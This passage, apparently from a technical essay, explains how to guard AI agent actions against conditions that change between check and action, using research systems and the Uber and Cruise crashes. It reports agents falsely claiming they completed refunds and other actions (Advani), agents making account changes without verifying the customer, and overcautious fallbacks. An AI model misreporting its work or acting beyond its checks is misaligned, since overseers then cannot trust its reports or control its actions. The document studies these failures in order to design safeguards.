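The guard then has to test the conditions and delete the file in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change the facts between the test and the deletion. Many databases can do this for their own records, using a single instruction that changes a record only if certain fields still have specified values. This is harder when the facts are stored elsewhere, such as on another drive.

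### A contract for a weather tool

Programmers often pair an operation's preconditions with postconditions, which must hold afterwards. Together they form the operation's contract. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote such contracts for the tools of language-model agents.

In one of their examples, a user asks for today's weather in New York. The weather tool's precondition is that the system's record of trusted facts contains a location. It does, so the system runs the tool, which returns "success", a temperature of 72 and the word "sunny". But the postcondition also requires a humidity reading, so the system discards the result, leaves its record unchanged and tries another weather tool. That tool's result includes a humidity of 65%, so the system accepts it and the model answers the user.

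The user probably didn't care about the humidity, so the contract rejected a good answer and caused one extra call. Postconditions were more useful against tools that reported success but returned nothing, which happened in 6.3% of calls in one set of tests. In those tests, GPT-5.2 completed an average of 57.0% of tasks with the full system, 52.5% without the preconditions and 46.2% without the postconditions.

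ToolGate's checks are not enough for the backup agent. ToolGate tests preconditions against its own record, which would still list Thursday's copy as intact after the drive failed. And because it tests postconditions after the tool has run, it can safely discard a bad weather report but can't undo a deletion by discarding the tool's report of it.

### Putting the rule on the tool

A rule can also fail because the program checks it in the wrong place. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tried two ways of enforcing a rule that simulated bank assistants must verify a customer's identity before changing any data.

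One version, the phase gate, moved each conversation through phases such as verification, planning and execution. When a conversation reached the execution phase, the program checked that the agent had verified the customer, and sent the conversation back if not. But the program had to infer the phase from the conversation so far, and if it inferred wrongly, the agent could change an account without passing the check.

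The other version, the tool gate, ignored phases. It intercepted every call that would change data and allowed it only if a successful verification was already on record. Otherwise it told the agent to verify the customer.

| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Tasks with an unverified change | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Phase gate | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
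| Tool gate | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The tool gate's design ensured that none of the agent's 467 changes went through unverified. The agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without a gate. The phase gate's completion rate was poor, but this may be because that version also limited which tools the agent could use in each phase.

However, there were few unverified changes for the gate to block in this test. Lim and colleagues tried it on one model, which had all the documents it needed and made unverified changes in only about 4 of 93 tasks without a gate. Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in 41.7% of tasks, so it would have been a much better model for testing whether an agent can still complete tasks when a gate repeatedly stops it. Written instructions cut Haiku's rate of unverified changes to 15.6%, but its completion rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

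A bank customer normally stays verified for the rest of the conversation, so a delay of a few seconds between the check and the change hardly matters. The delay matters more for Thursday's backup, which can fail at any moment.

### Which changes should stop an action

If the facts can change, the guard needs a way to determine which changes matter. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent trying to promote a snapshot, that is, to make a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows this. The snapshot's record is at version 17, and the database raises this number whenever the record changes.

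The researchers compared three guards. The global guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. The version guard blocks it if the snapshot's own record has a new version number. The predicate guard checks the conditions themselves, regardless of version numbers: the snapshot must have passed validation, be undamaged and not yet be promoted, and policy must allow the promotion.

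| What happens before the promotion | Global guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, and the record moves to version 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit updates the record to version 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Someone writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Blocking it after the audit or the note would be a benign block, which means refusing a safe action.

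Zheng and colleagues ran sixteen operations of this sort on a real database, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They tested each guard on 3,520 scripted decisions. A second program made its change at the worst possible moment, which was just before the write or, for guards that checked in a separate step, between the check and the write.

| Guard | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Safe changes blocked | Safe completions, of all decisions |
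|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than having no guard. Five of the eleven test conditions (45.5%) contained a harmful change, and all of these changes occurred between the check and the action. The predicate guard could complete more than 54.5% of the tasks because a task also counted as complete if another program had already done the same job.

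The 45.5% is a poor estimate of how often a separate check would fail in ordinary use. When changes happened at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, compared with up to 66.0% with no guard in similar tests. A separate check therefore removes most of the danger from an agent's long thinking time, though an attacker who can choose when a change happens could still get past it.

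The version guard makes more benign blocks when harmless changes are more common. In the busiest random-timing tests, it made them in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of other programs' changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global guard 3.5%. The predicate guard's check adds little delay, taking about a fifth of a millisecond in the scripted tests.

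### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The predicate guard's perfect score depends on having the right conditions. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, the guard let through every action that a policy change had made unsafe. When they kept the condition but had the guard read an outdated copy of the policy, it let through actions whose permission had just been withdrawn.

They then tested five hazards that the guard's conditions didn't cover:

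- deleting a file that another job has just started to use
- granting access after the approval for it has expired
- promoting a snapshot when someone has already promoted a newer one
- replacing a password or key while another replacement is under way
- adding workers to a job when the quota has run out

The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The version and global guards blocked three of them, because the change had modified the record they monitored. All three guards missed the other two, the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which were recorded in other tables.

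The cruder version guard makes sense when a mistake would do serious harm, because although it blocks many actions needlessly, it also catches some harmful changes that nobody anticipated. The backup agent deletes only one file a night, so a few needless refusals would matter little, and its builder might reasonably use both guards.

A condition that depends on another record is also hard to add. For the file that another job had started to use, the researchers made the deletion instruction check the other table for such uses. This worked if the other job had finished recording its use before the deletion started. If the two overlapped, the deletion could read the table as it was before the use appeared, and it went ahead in all 100 trials. The researchers then made both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else, so that one had to wait for the other, and no unsafe deletions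 occurred.

The backup agent has the same problem, because whether it can safely delete Monday's copy depends on the state of Thursday's. A single instruction that mentions both copies isn't necessarily indivisible. Every program that can change or delete Thursday's copy has to use the same lock.

### Keeping the model out of the check

A version guard needs a record of which version of the data the agent saw. In one design, the model includes the version number in its tool call. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 proposals from three small models, and 4.9% of the resulting decisions led to unsafe writes. When the program itself recorded the version as it served the data, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

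The guard can let an unsafe write through when a model gives the wrong version number. Suppose the model reads version 17 but writes 18. If validation then fails and moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number far more reliably, and their rates of unsafe writes were at most 1.1%. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the program already has the version number and doesn't need to get it from a model.

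The models' confidence didn't distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones either. The researchers asked each model how sure it was and measured how often a safe proposal got a higher confidence score than an unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the six models scored between 0.40 and 0.57. This is unsurprising, because a model can't detect a change that happens after it has looked. A guard that let confident proposals through unchecked would therefore be useless here.

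### A theorem about checking and acting

In *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, Fernandez (2026) proves that the problem with separate checks is general. He calls a system split if it decides in one step and acts in another, and atomic if it does both in one step with no state in between.

Write *s* for the state of the world when the system decides, *s*\* for the state when it acts, and Adm(*s*, *a*) for "action *a* is allowed in state *s*". The theorem is that every split system has a possible run in which it carries out *a* although Adm(*s*\*, *a*) is false, while an atomic system has no such run. It relies on these assumptions:

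- At least one action is allowed in some state, and an outside change can make it forbidden.
- The system can't prevent, delay or reorder outside changes.
- Outside changes can happen at any point between the decision and the action.
- The system decides using the current state and can't foresee later changes.

The proof constructs the bad run. The system approves *a* in state *s*, an outside change turns *s* into *s*\*, where *a* is forbidden, and the system carries out *a* because the approval is already on record. (Fernandez's assumptions don't quite say that the action that was allowed is the same one that becomes forbidden, but the proof needs this, and most real systems satisfy it.)

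The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, because if a change can always happen during the gap, sometimes one will. But the theorem does rule out some tempting remedies. Neither a cleverer policy nor more data closes the gap, and checking again just before acting only shortens it. Locks and database transactions do work, and Fernandez counts them as ways of making a system atomic.

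The result also applies to human approval. If a supervisor approves the deletion at 2:04 and the drive fails at 2:05, her approval is as out of date as the agent's own check by the time the deletion runs at 2:06. The system has to test the conditions again in the same step as the deletion.

Fernandez claims that split systems can't guarantee that every action is allowed when it happens, not that they are useless. How much this matters depends on how often circumstances change and how bad a mistake would be.

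### Payments, email and physical actions

In Fernandez's example, a policy approves a money transfer, and then another transaction lowers the balance before the debit. A bank can avoid this by checking the balance and debiting the account in a single transaction, since its own ledger records both. It can't do the same with facts outside the ledger, such as whether the invoice is genuine or the goods have arrived. The theorem's assumptions hold for those facts, and a gap remains between checking them and debiting the account.

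Sometimes the agent can send the condition with the command. For example, it can place a limit order to buy shares only at or below a stated price, and the stock exchange applies the limit when the trade takes place. Even if the agent reasoned from an old price, it can't pay more than the limit.

Fewer conditions can be enforced when an agent sends email. A mail service could refuse to send a draft that has changed since the agent reviewed it, because the service holds the draft. It can't check whether the recipient still works at the company, or stop them from leaving a minute later. The recipient may also read the message hours after it was sent, when the facts in it are no longer true.

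Physical actions fit the theorem least well. A person can step in front of a robot arm after any check, and no software lock can prevent that. The theorem also treats an action as a single instantaneous change, but a movement takes time and has to remain safe throughout. For a few conditions, engineers can build in hardware that stops the action when the condition no longer holds. A microwave oven, for example, has switches that cut the power when someone opens the door. This works when a switch or sensor can detect the change quickly and stopping is safe.

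The backup agent is somewhere in between. A lock can stop other programs from touching Thursday's copy, but it can't stop the drive from failing. Even an atomic check only ensures that the copy was intact at the moment of deletion. If the drive fails a second later, the agent has met every condition and the company still has no backup. The builder could guard against this by requiring something stricter, such as two intact newer copies on different drives.

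### Web pages that change under an agent

An agent that uses a web browser often has no access to the database behind the page, so it can't attach conditions to its actions there. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten such agents on pages that changed while the agents were thinking. In one case, a subscription pop-up covered the button that the agent was about to click. In another, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked "buy".

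All ten agents failed at least some cases. Three agents that selected buttons by their identity in the page's code, rather than by their position on the screen, avoided the wrong clicks. They still bought at the new price, because only the number next to the button had changed.

The researchers then added a safeguard to one of the agents. While the agent plans, the browser records changes to the page's text and structure and to the size of its elements. Just before the agent acts, the program checks this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels the action and alerts the user.

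The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check, even when its instructions included a warning. Adding the check prevented failure in all ten attempts at each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap from about 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds.

Like the global guard, though, this check reacts to nearly any change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can stop the agent unnecessarily. Every test case contained a harmful change, so the results don't show how often the check would stop the agent over harmless changes on ordinary pages.

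The gap remains because browsers have no command that checks a page and acts on it in one step. The researchers suggest adding one. The agent would submit its click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. This would protect against the pop-up. For the ticket, it would be safer still if the seller's server accepted a maximum price, since the price on the page may be out of date.

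### Working out the conditions from the command

Writing conditions for every tool takes effort, but some can be worked out automatically. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *StateMirror*. They first examined 4,398 recorded runs and found that about 8% of tool calls assumed something false about the workspace, such as the existence of a missing file or piece of code. More than 85% of these errors concerned file locations or the contents of Python packages, which a program can easily look up.

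Before each command runs, StateMirror reads it and lists the conditions that must be true for the command to work. For example, if an agent writes a script that imports `DVC` from the package `dvc`, the package must exist and contain `DVC`. If StateMirror finds the package but no `DVC` inside it, it warns the agent that `DVC` is missing. If it can't tell whether a condition is true, it lets the command through.

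StateMirror was tested on 2,508 commands, of which 1,401 relied on a false assumption. It caught 72.2% of those, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. The best of three language models given the same job caught 53.5%, with 69.4% of its warnings correct, and took about 18 seconds per command, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. In a live test on 79 tasks, StateMirror's warnings reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% without lowering the share of tasks it solved.

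StateMirror missed 390 false assumptions, 288 of them because it failed to work out from the command or its files what had to be true. Only 13 of the misses came from looking up facts in the workspace, which suggests that testing a condition is easier than identifying it. StateMirror also leaves a short gap between its check and the command, but this matters little for most of the errors it looks for, because a script that imports a missing item fails when it runs.

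### Who writes the conditions

StateMirror finds assumptions about whether a command can run, not whether it should. Given a command to delete Monday's backup, it could confirm that the file exists and let the deletion proceed. The reason for keeping the file depends on Thursday's copy, which the command doesn't mention.

Somebody who understands the task has to supply that condition. The builder can write a fixed list of conditions for each dangerous tool, but she may overlook something, as with the five hazards that escaped the predicate guard. The agent could instead turn its reasons for each decision into conditions, which might include some that no fixed list would, such as "the auditor has not asked us to keep Monday's files". But an agent that has misunderstood the situation may write conditions that are true but irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that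 conditions inferred by language models tend to be incomplete.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent add conditions to the builder's list but never remove any. A bad addition may then block a deletion unnecessarily, but it can't allow one that the builder's conditions would have stopped.

Some reasons can't be turned into a test. No program can look up whether anyone will need Monday's backup, whether a letter will reassure an angry customer, or whether the user would approve of a purchase. The builder can substitute something testable, such as "nobody has opened this file for thirty days", but a backup can meet that condition and still be needed, because nobody opens backups until something goes wrong.

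When a decision rests on a judgment, the guard can at least test whether the basis for that judgment has changed. Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, reads version 17 of the letter and finds it suitable. Before sending the letter, the mail tool can check that it is still at version 17 and that the customer hasn't written again. The version guard was too strict for promoting snapshots, but it suits this case because no program can tell which edits would have changed the reviewer's mind. It can't show that the reviewer was right, or detect a change in the customer's mood that leaves no trace in the record.

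## Choosing a response when the situation is not the one planned for

When a guard blocks the deletion of Monday's backup, the disk is nearly full and tonight's backup still needs space. The agent has to choose again, and it has roughly seven options.

| Response | When it makes sense | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The change doesn't affect the reasons for the action | The agent can tell which changes matter |
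| Observe again | A missing or doubtful fact is cheap to check | Nothing gets much worse in the meantime |
| Repair the plan | One detail has changed, such as a file's location | The rest of the plan still fits |
| Replan | The reason for the action has gone but the goal remains | There is time to think, and the new facts are right |
| Ask | The choice depends on what somebody wants or will allow | Somebody will answer in time |
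| Stop | The agent knows of no acceptable action | Staying as things are is safe |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Harm is close and the complex system may be wrong | The simpler controller can still cope |

The choice depends mainly on how quickly things get worse while the agent decides. If the disk will be full in six hours, the backup agent can test Thursday's copy again and call someone if the test fails. If it will be full in two minutes, the agent should first pause whatever is writing to the disk. The builder should also decide in advance when the agent must ask for permission, because models often ask less than they say they would.

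### When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

An agent that reconsidered everything whenever anything changed would never finish a task. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who imagined Sam and his wine, built a theory of intention around this problem in 1987. People have limited time to deliberate, so they form intentions that settle questions in advance. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train stops comparing it with the bus, works out how to reach the station, and turns down a breakfast meeting that would clash. Intentions save effort only if people don't keep reconsidering them, but a sensible person would reconsider this one after hearing that the train drivers are on strike.

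Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed the idea in formal logic in 1990. In their definition, an agent with a persistent goal keeps it until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. They called an agent that drops a goal only under these two conditions fanatical, and added a third condition, under which the agent may drop a goal when it stops believing the reason for having it.

The backup agent should therefore stop trying to free space once there is enough, once it can't free any, or once nobody needs it. Deleting Monday's file is only a means to that goal, and the agent chose it because Thursday's copy was intact. If Thursday's drive fails, the agent should cancel the deletion and keep looking for space elsewhere.

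Cohen and Levesque pointed out a problem with such conditions in a story about a household robot whose owner asks for the last beer in the house. The robot fetches the bottle, smashes it and leaves. It later explains that it may drop a commitment that has become impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible. An agent's rules for dropping commitments therefore need to exclude obstacles that the agent creates itself.

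*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching them in time. Bold agents finished each plan before thinking again, while cautious agents reconsidered at every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. But bold agents did worse when the world changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

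Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes a minute, and reconsidering takes six seconds. Both agents think once at the start, so the cautious agent makes nine extra checks on the way, which take 54 seconds if the hole stays. If the hole vanishes at a random point, the cautious agent saves an average of four and a half minutes of walking and spends about half a minute on checks. It therefore saves time overall if holes vanish on more than about one walk in five. If reconsidering took a full minute, the checks would take longer than the walking they saved, so the cautious agent would lose time however often holes vanished.

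A language model may reason too slowly to keep up, as in the balloon test, so it makes sense to let ordinary code watch the few facts the plan depends on and have the model reconsider only when one of them changes. The backup agent could then keep to its plan unless there was a change in the state of Thursday's copy, the rule on deletions or the amount of free space.

### Finding the part of a plan that still works

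In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described how a robot could find out how much of its plan was still usable. Their robot, Shakey, moved between rooms and pushed boxes. For each step of a plan, their program worked out which conditions had to hold for that step and all later ones to succeed. Before each action, it searched backwards from the end of the plan for the latest step whose conditions held, and continued from there.

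Suppose the backup agent's plan is to copy Thursday's backup to a second drive, verify the copy, delete Monday's file and start tonight's backup. If somebody has already deleted Monday's file and the second copy is sound, the agent can go straight to tonight's backup. If the second copy is damaged, the agent copies Thursday's backup again. If Thursday's original has failed too, no step's conditions hold and the agent needs a new plan. The same search determines whether the agent continues, repairs or replans, provided somebody has correctly described what each step requires and does.

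*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes a similar approach for web pages designed to mislead agents. Its program, Veer, works alongside an ordinary shopping agent. Suppose a shop has added a warranty that the user didn't request. Clicking "checkout" is still the right action, but it would now buy the warranty too. Veer plans a series of clicks to remove the warranty while keeping the rest of the basket. For each click, it records the expected effect and the earlier clicks it depends on.

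After every click, Veer compares the page with the expected effect. If they differ, it abandons the remaining clicks, because they may depend on a change that never happened. It then reads the page again and, if it can, plans another way to remove the warranty. A misleading page can change the steps Veer takes, but its objective is supposed to stay the same.

On 88 tasks that each contained one deceptive feature, the agent completed 85.2% without being deceived when it had Veer and 60.2% when it did not. The next-best defence reached 69.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to changing the page before acting, so these figures don't show how much the comparison of expected and observed effects contributed.

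Another of their tests shows why a builder shouldn't judge a fallback by its completion rate alone. On 315 shopping tasks, Veer lowered the completion rate from 47.6% to 41.0%. But for 90 of them, the benchmark specified no safe way to finish once the agent had met the deception, for example because the price had changed. The reported percentages imply that the unprotected agent completed about 37 of these 90, all with a deceptive outcome, and that Veer completed none. On the other 225 tasks, Veer raised the completion rate from 50.2% to 57.3%.

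### Holding an action and rejecting it

Sometimes the agent can't tell whether a condition holds. The deletion is wrong if the integrity check on Thursday's copy reports damage, but it may be fine if the check times out. If a guard returns "blocked" in both cases, the agent has to guess whether to rerun the check or find another plan.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents that change engineering models. The system keeps one list of confirmed violations and another of required facts that are still unknown. It rejects an action if there is any confirmed violation, and holds the action if there are no violations but a required fact is missing. It can approve the action only when both lists are empty and the other requirements for that kind of decision are met.

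The main example is a cooling plate for a battery. The pressure drop across the plate must not exceed 45 kilopascals at normal flow or 60 at a higher flow. The system rejects a design with a drop of 98 at normal flow, even if other results are missing. If a design passes at normal flow but has no result for the higher flow, the system puts it on hold until somebody runs the second simulation. If another task has changed the official design in the meantime, the system can also require the agent to rebase its change, which means redoing it from the new version.

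When an action has both a violation and an unknown, the system rejects it but keeps the unknown on record in case the agent repairs the violation. Suppose the company's rule forbids deletions before midnight and the check on Thursday's copy has timed out. Waiting until midnight satisfies the rule, but the agent still has to find out whether the copy is intact.

Prototypes of the design made no hazardous changes in 29 test cases, though Wang and colleagues warn that this measures conformity to their specification and isn't an estimate of safety. A hold also needs a time limit. The disk keeps filling while the backup agent waits for a check that may never finish, so the agent should call a person after a set time.

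### Handing over while recovery is still possible

An agent that is failing may not be able to rescue itself. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, therefore uses two controllers. A complex one normally runs the machine and performs well, but nobody can verify it completely. The backup is simple enough for engineers to trust, even if it is slower or less comfortable. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

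The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The simple controller can bring the machine to safety only from certain states, called the recovery region, so a separate program has to switch to it before the machine leaves that region. At each check, the program works out whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety if the complex one gave the worst possible commands until the next check. If not, it switches immediately, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

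Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can brake at 5 m/s², and braking starts one second after the program decides to switch. The vehicle covers 10 metres during the delay and then needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its braking. The total is

10 × 1 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 10 = 20 metres

so the program must switch at least 20 metres before the obstacle. If it switches at 19 metres, the vehicle will still be moving at about 3 m/s when it hits. The distance is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

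| Assumption that changes | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20 m |
| A wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s² | 30 m |
| The complex controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 25.4 m |
| The vehicle starts at 20 m/s | 60 m |

The same reasoning applies outside vehicles. If the disk can fill at 2 gigabytes a minute and a person takes up to half an hour to respond, a simple program should call for help while at least 60 gigabytes are still free. Much office work has no equivalent of braking, however, because no simple program can take over a task like negotiating a contract, even at slightly lower quality. The simple controller can then only pause the work and call a person, which helps only if the work can stay paused for a while.

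### Uber in Tempe: braking held back

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
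|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 mph | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It predicts that she will be fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
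| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | It sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the pedestrian was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the system held back its braking, as it was designed to, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit, the system waited one second to check the hazard and look for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over, but the system gave her no alert when the wait began. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent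 the collision after the wait, the system would slow the car only gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

By the formula above, a car travelling at 44.6 mph that waits one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop. This car was 48 metres from the point of impact about 2.5 seconds beforehand, when the system still placed the woman in the next lane. The recorded speeds suggest that immediate braking at 7 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the speed of the collision from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the wait alone would probably have left the speed at impact at 30 mph or more.

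The Volvo's own, simpler system could brake for pedestrians and was the closest thing this car had to a Simplex-style backup. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

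That left the operator as the fallback. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The design depended on her watching the road, but during the drive she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber's cameras recorded this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

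### Cruise in San Francisco: a pullover after a misread collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked too late and ran over her. It stopped and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. The distance comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

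The car was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds later. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again. It reached 7.7 mph and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise had designed the car to choose a response according to the kind of collision. After a serious frontal impact, it would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious one, it would pull over to the outermost lane to avoid stopping in traffic. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg because the car's body blocked their view of the rest of her. The system inferred that she was beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

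The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system didn't accept the position as a suitable place to stop. The pullover therefore depended on two errors, one about the woman and one about the road.

Other evidence contradicted the diagnosis. The woman's legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and a wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement. The system eventually detected that the wheels were turning at different rates, treated this as a fault and stopped. This check did not depend on working out where the pedestrian was. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

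Engineers call the state that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this is only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and not necessarily the option with the lowest risk. He argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. In the industrial design's terms, the pedestrian's location was a required unknown, so the system should have put the pullover on hold.

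Uber's car in Tempe waited when it should have acted. A builder who had learned only "react faster" from that might have built something like the pullover, in which Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed put. The two cars risked different things by waiting. At 43 mph, Uber's car came about 19 metres closer to the woman during each second of delay. Cruise's car had already stopped, so waiting another ten seconds would mostly have held up traffic and kept the car on top of someone it couldn't safely move off by itself. When staying put does little harm and moving could do serious harm, it makes sense to require much stronger evidence before moving.

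### What has changed since

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after changing most of the features that had contributed to the Tempe crash. The car no longer waited before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. Braking could build up four times as fast. The system kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also worked with Volvo to keep the car's original braking system on and to decide whether that system or Uber's had priority when both commanded the brakes.

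Uber reported that removing the wait had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. In the company's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the updated version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. The update was not used in a driverless service for long, if at all. By the time the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), Cruise had ceased business operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads. The company had also agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent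 order for crash*, 2024).

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Several of them concern the people who have to deal with a car once its own fallback has run out:

- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*.
- They must publish instructions for emergency crews on how to move a car out of traffic and find out whether anyone is inside. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that they must also respond promptly when officials order vehicles out of an area.
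- Remote staff must meet standards for training and qualifications, and companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Reporting both hard braking and immobilised vehicles seems useful because it shows the problems an overcautious fallback causes. A company that stopped its cars whenever a situation was unclear would have few collisions to report but many stranded cars. Uber's engineers had a real problem with false alarms, and such data would help others measure theirs.

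### Giving the fallback its own conditions

Fallbacks also depend on assumptions, though builders tend to treat them as if they didn't. Uber's design relied on an attentive operator, and Cruise's relied on nobody being under the car. Even stopping relies on the place being safe to stop in, which a railway crossing is not.

A fallback therefore needs a list of conditions, just as the original action does. Where possible, the system should check those conditions using information other than what led to the problem. Cruise's car chose its response to a collision based on its own faulty account of that collision. Other things being equal, a fallback that depends on fewer facts is safer, because an agent usually needs a fallback when it has just got some facts wrong. For example, staying stopped after hitting something depends on fewer facts than finding a better place to park.

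The backup agent's obvious fallback is to keep every file, pause the jobs that are filling the disk and call the administrator. Keeping the files is easy to reverse, unlike deleting them. But some jobs may not be able to wait. If one of them records customers' payments, pausing it could do more damage than losing Monday's backup, so the builder needs to list the jobs that the agent may pause.

The fallback also assumes that the administrator is awake and that the message gets through. The builder can have the message go to a second person if nobody replies within ten minutes. She can also fill a spare disk and trigger the fallback to check that the message arrives. It won't if the messaging program must first write to a log on the full disk.

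## Confirming the effect and recovering from a wrong action

Even when a guard lets the deletion of Monday's backup through, the file may still be there afterwards, whatever the tool reports.

Agents often report success in cases like this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what simulated customer-service agents told customers with the final state of the database. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, although those tasks may have differed in other ways.

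A second model that reads the transcript is a poor safeguard. Confident wording misled Advani's model judges, and the best of them ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What to do after each command

The program that runs the agent should look at the storage itself:

1. Before the command, write down the intended effect. Monday's file will be gone, Thursday's copy will still be intact, and free space will have grown by about the size of Monday's file.
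2. After the command, read the result from the system that holds the facts. Here that is the disk, not the tool's message or the agent's summary.
3. If the two differ, or the reading fails, hold every step that depends on the deletion. Tonight's backup has to wait, but unrelated jobs can continue.
4. Undo the damage, or compensate for it if nobody can undo it, and check again.

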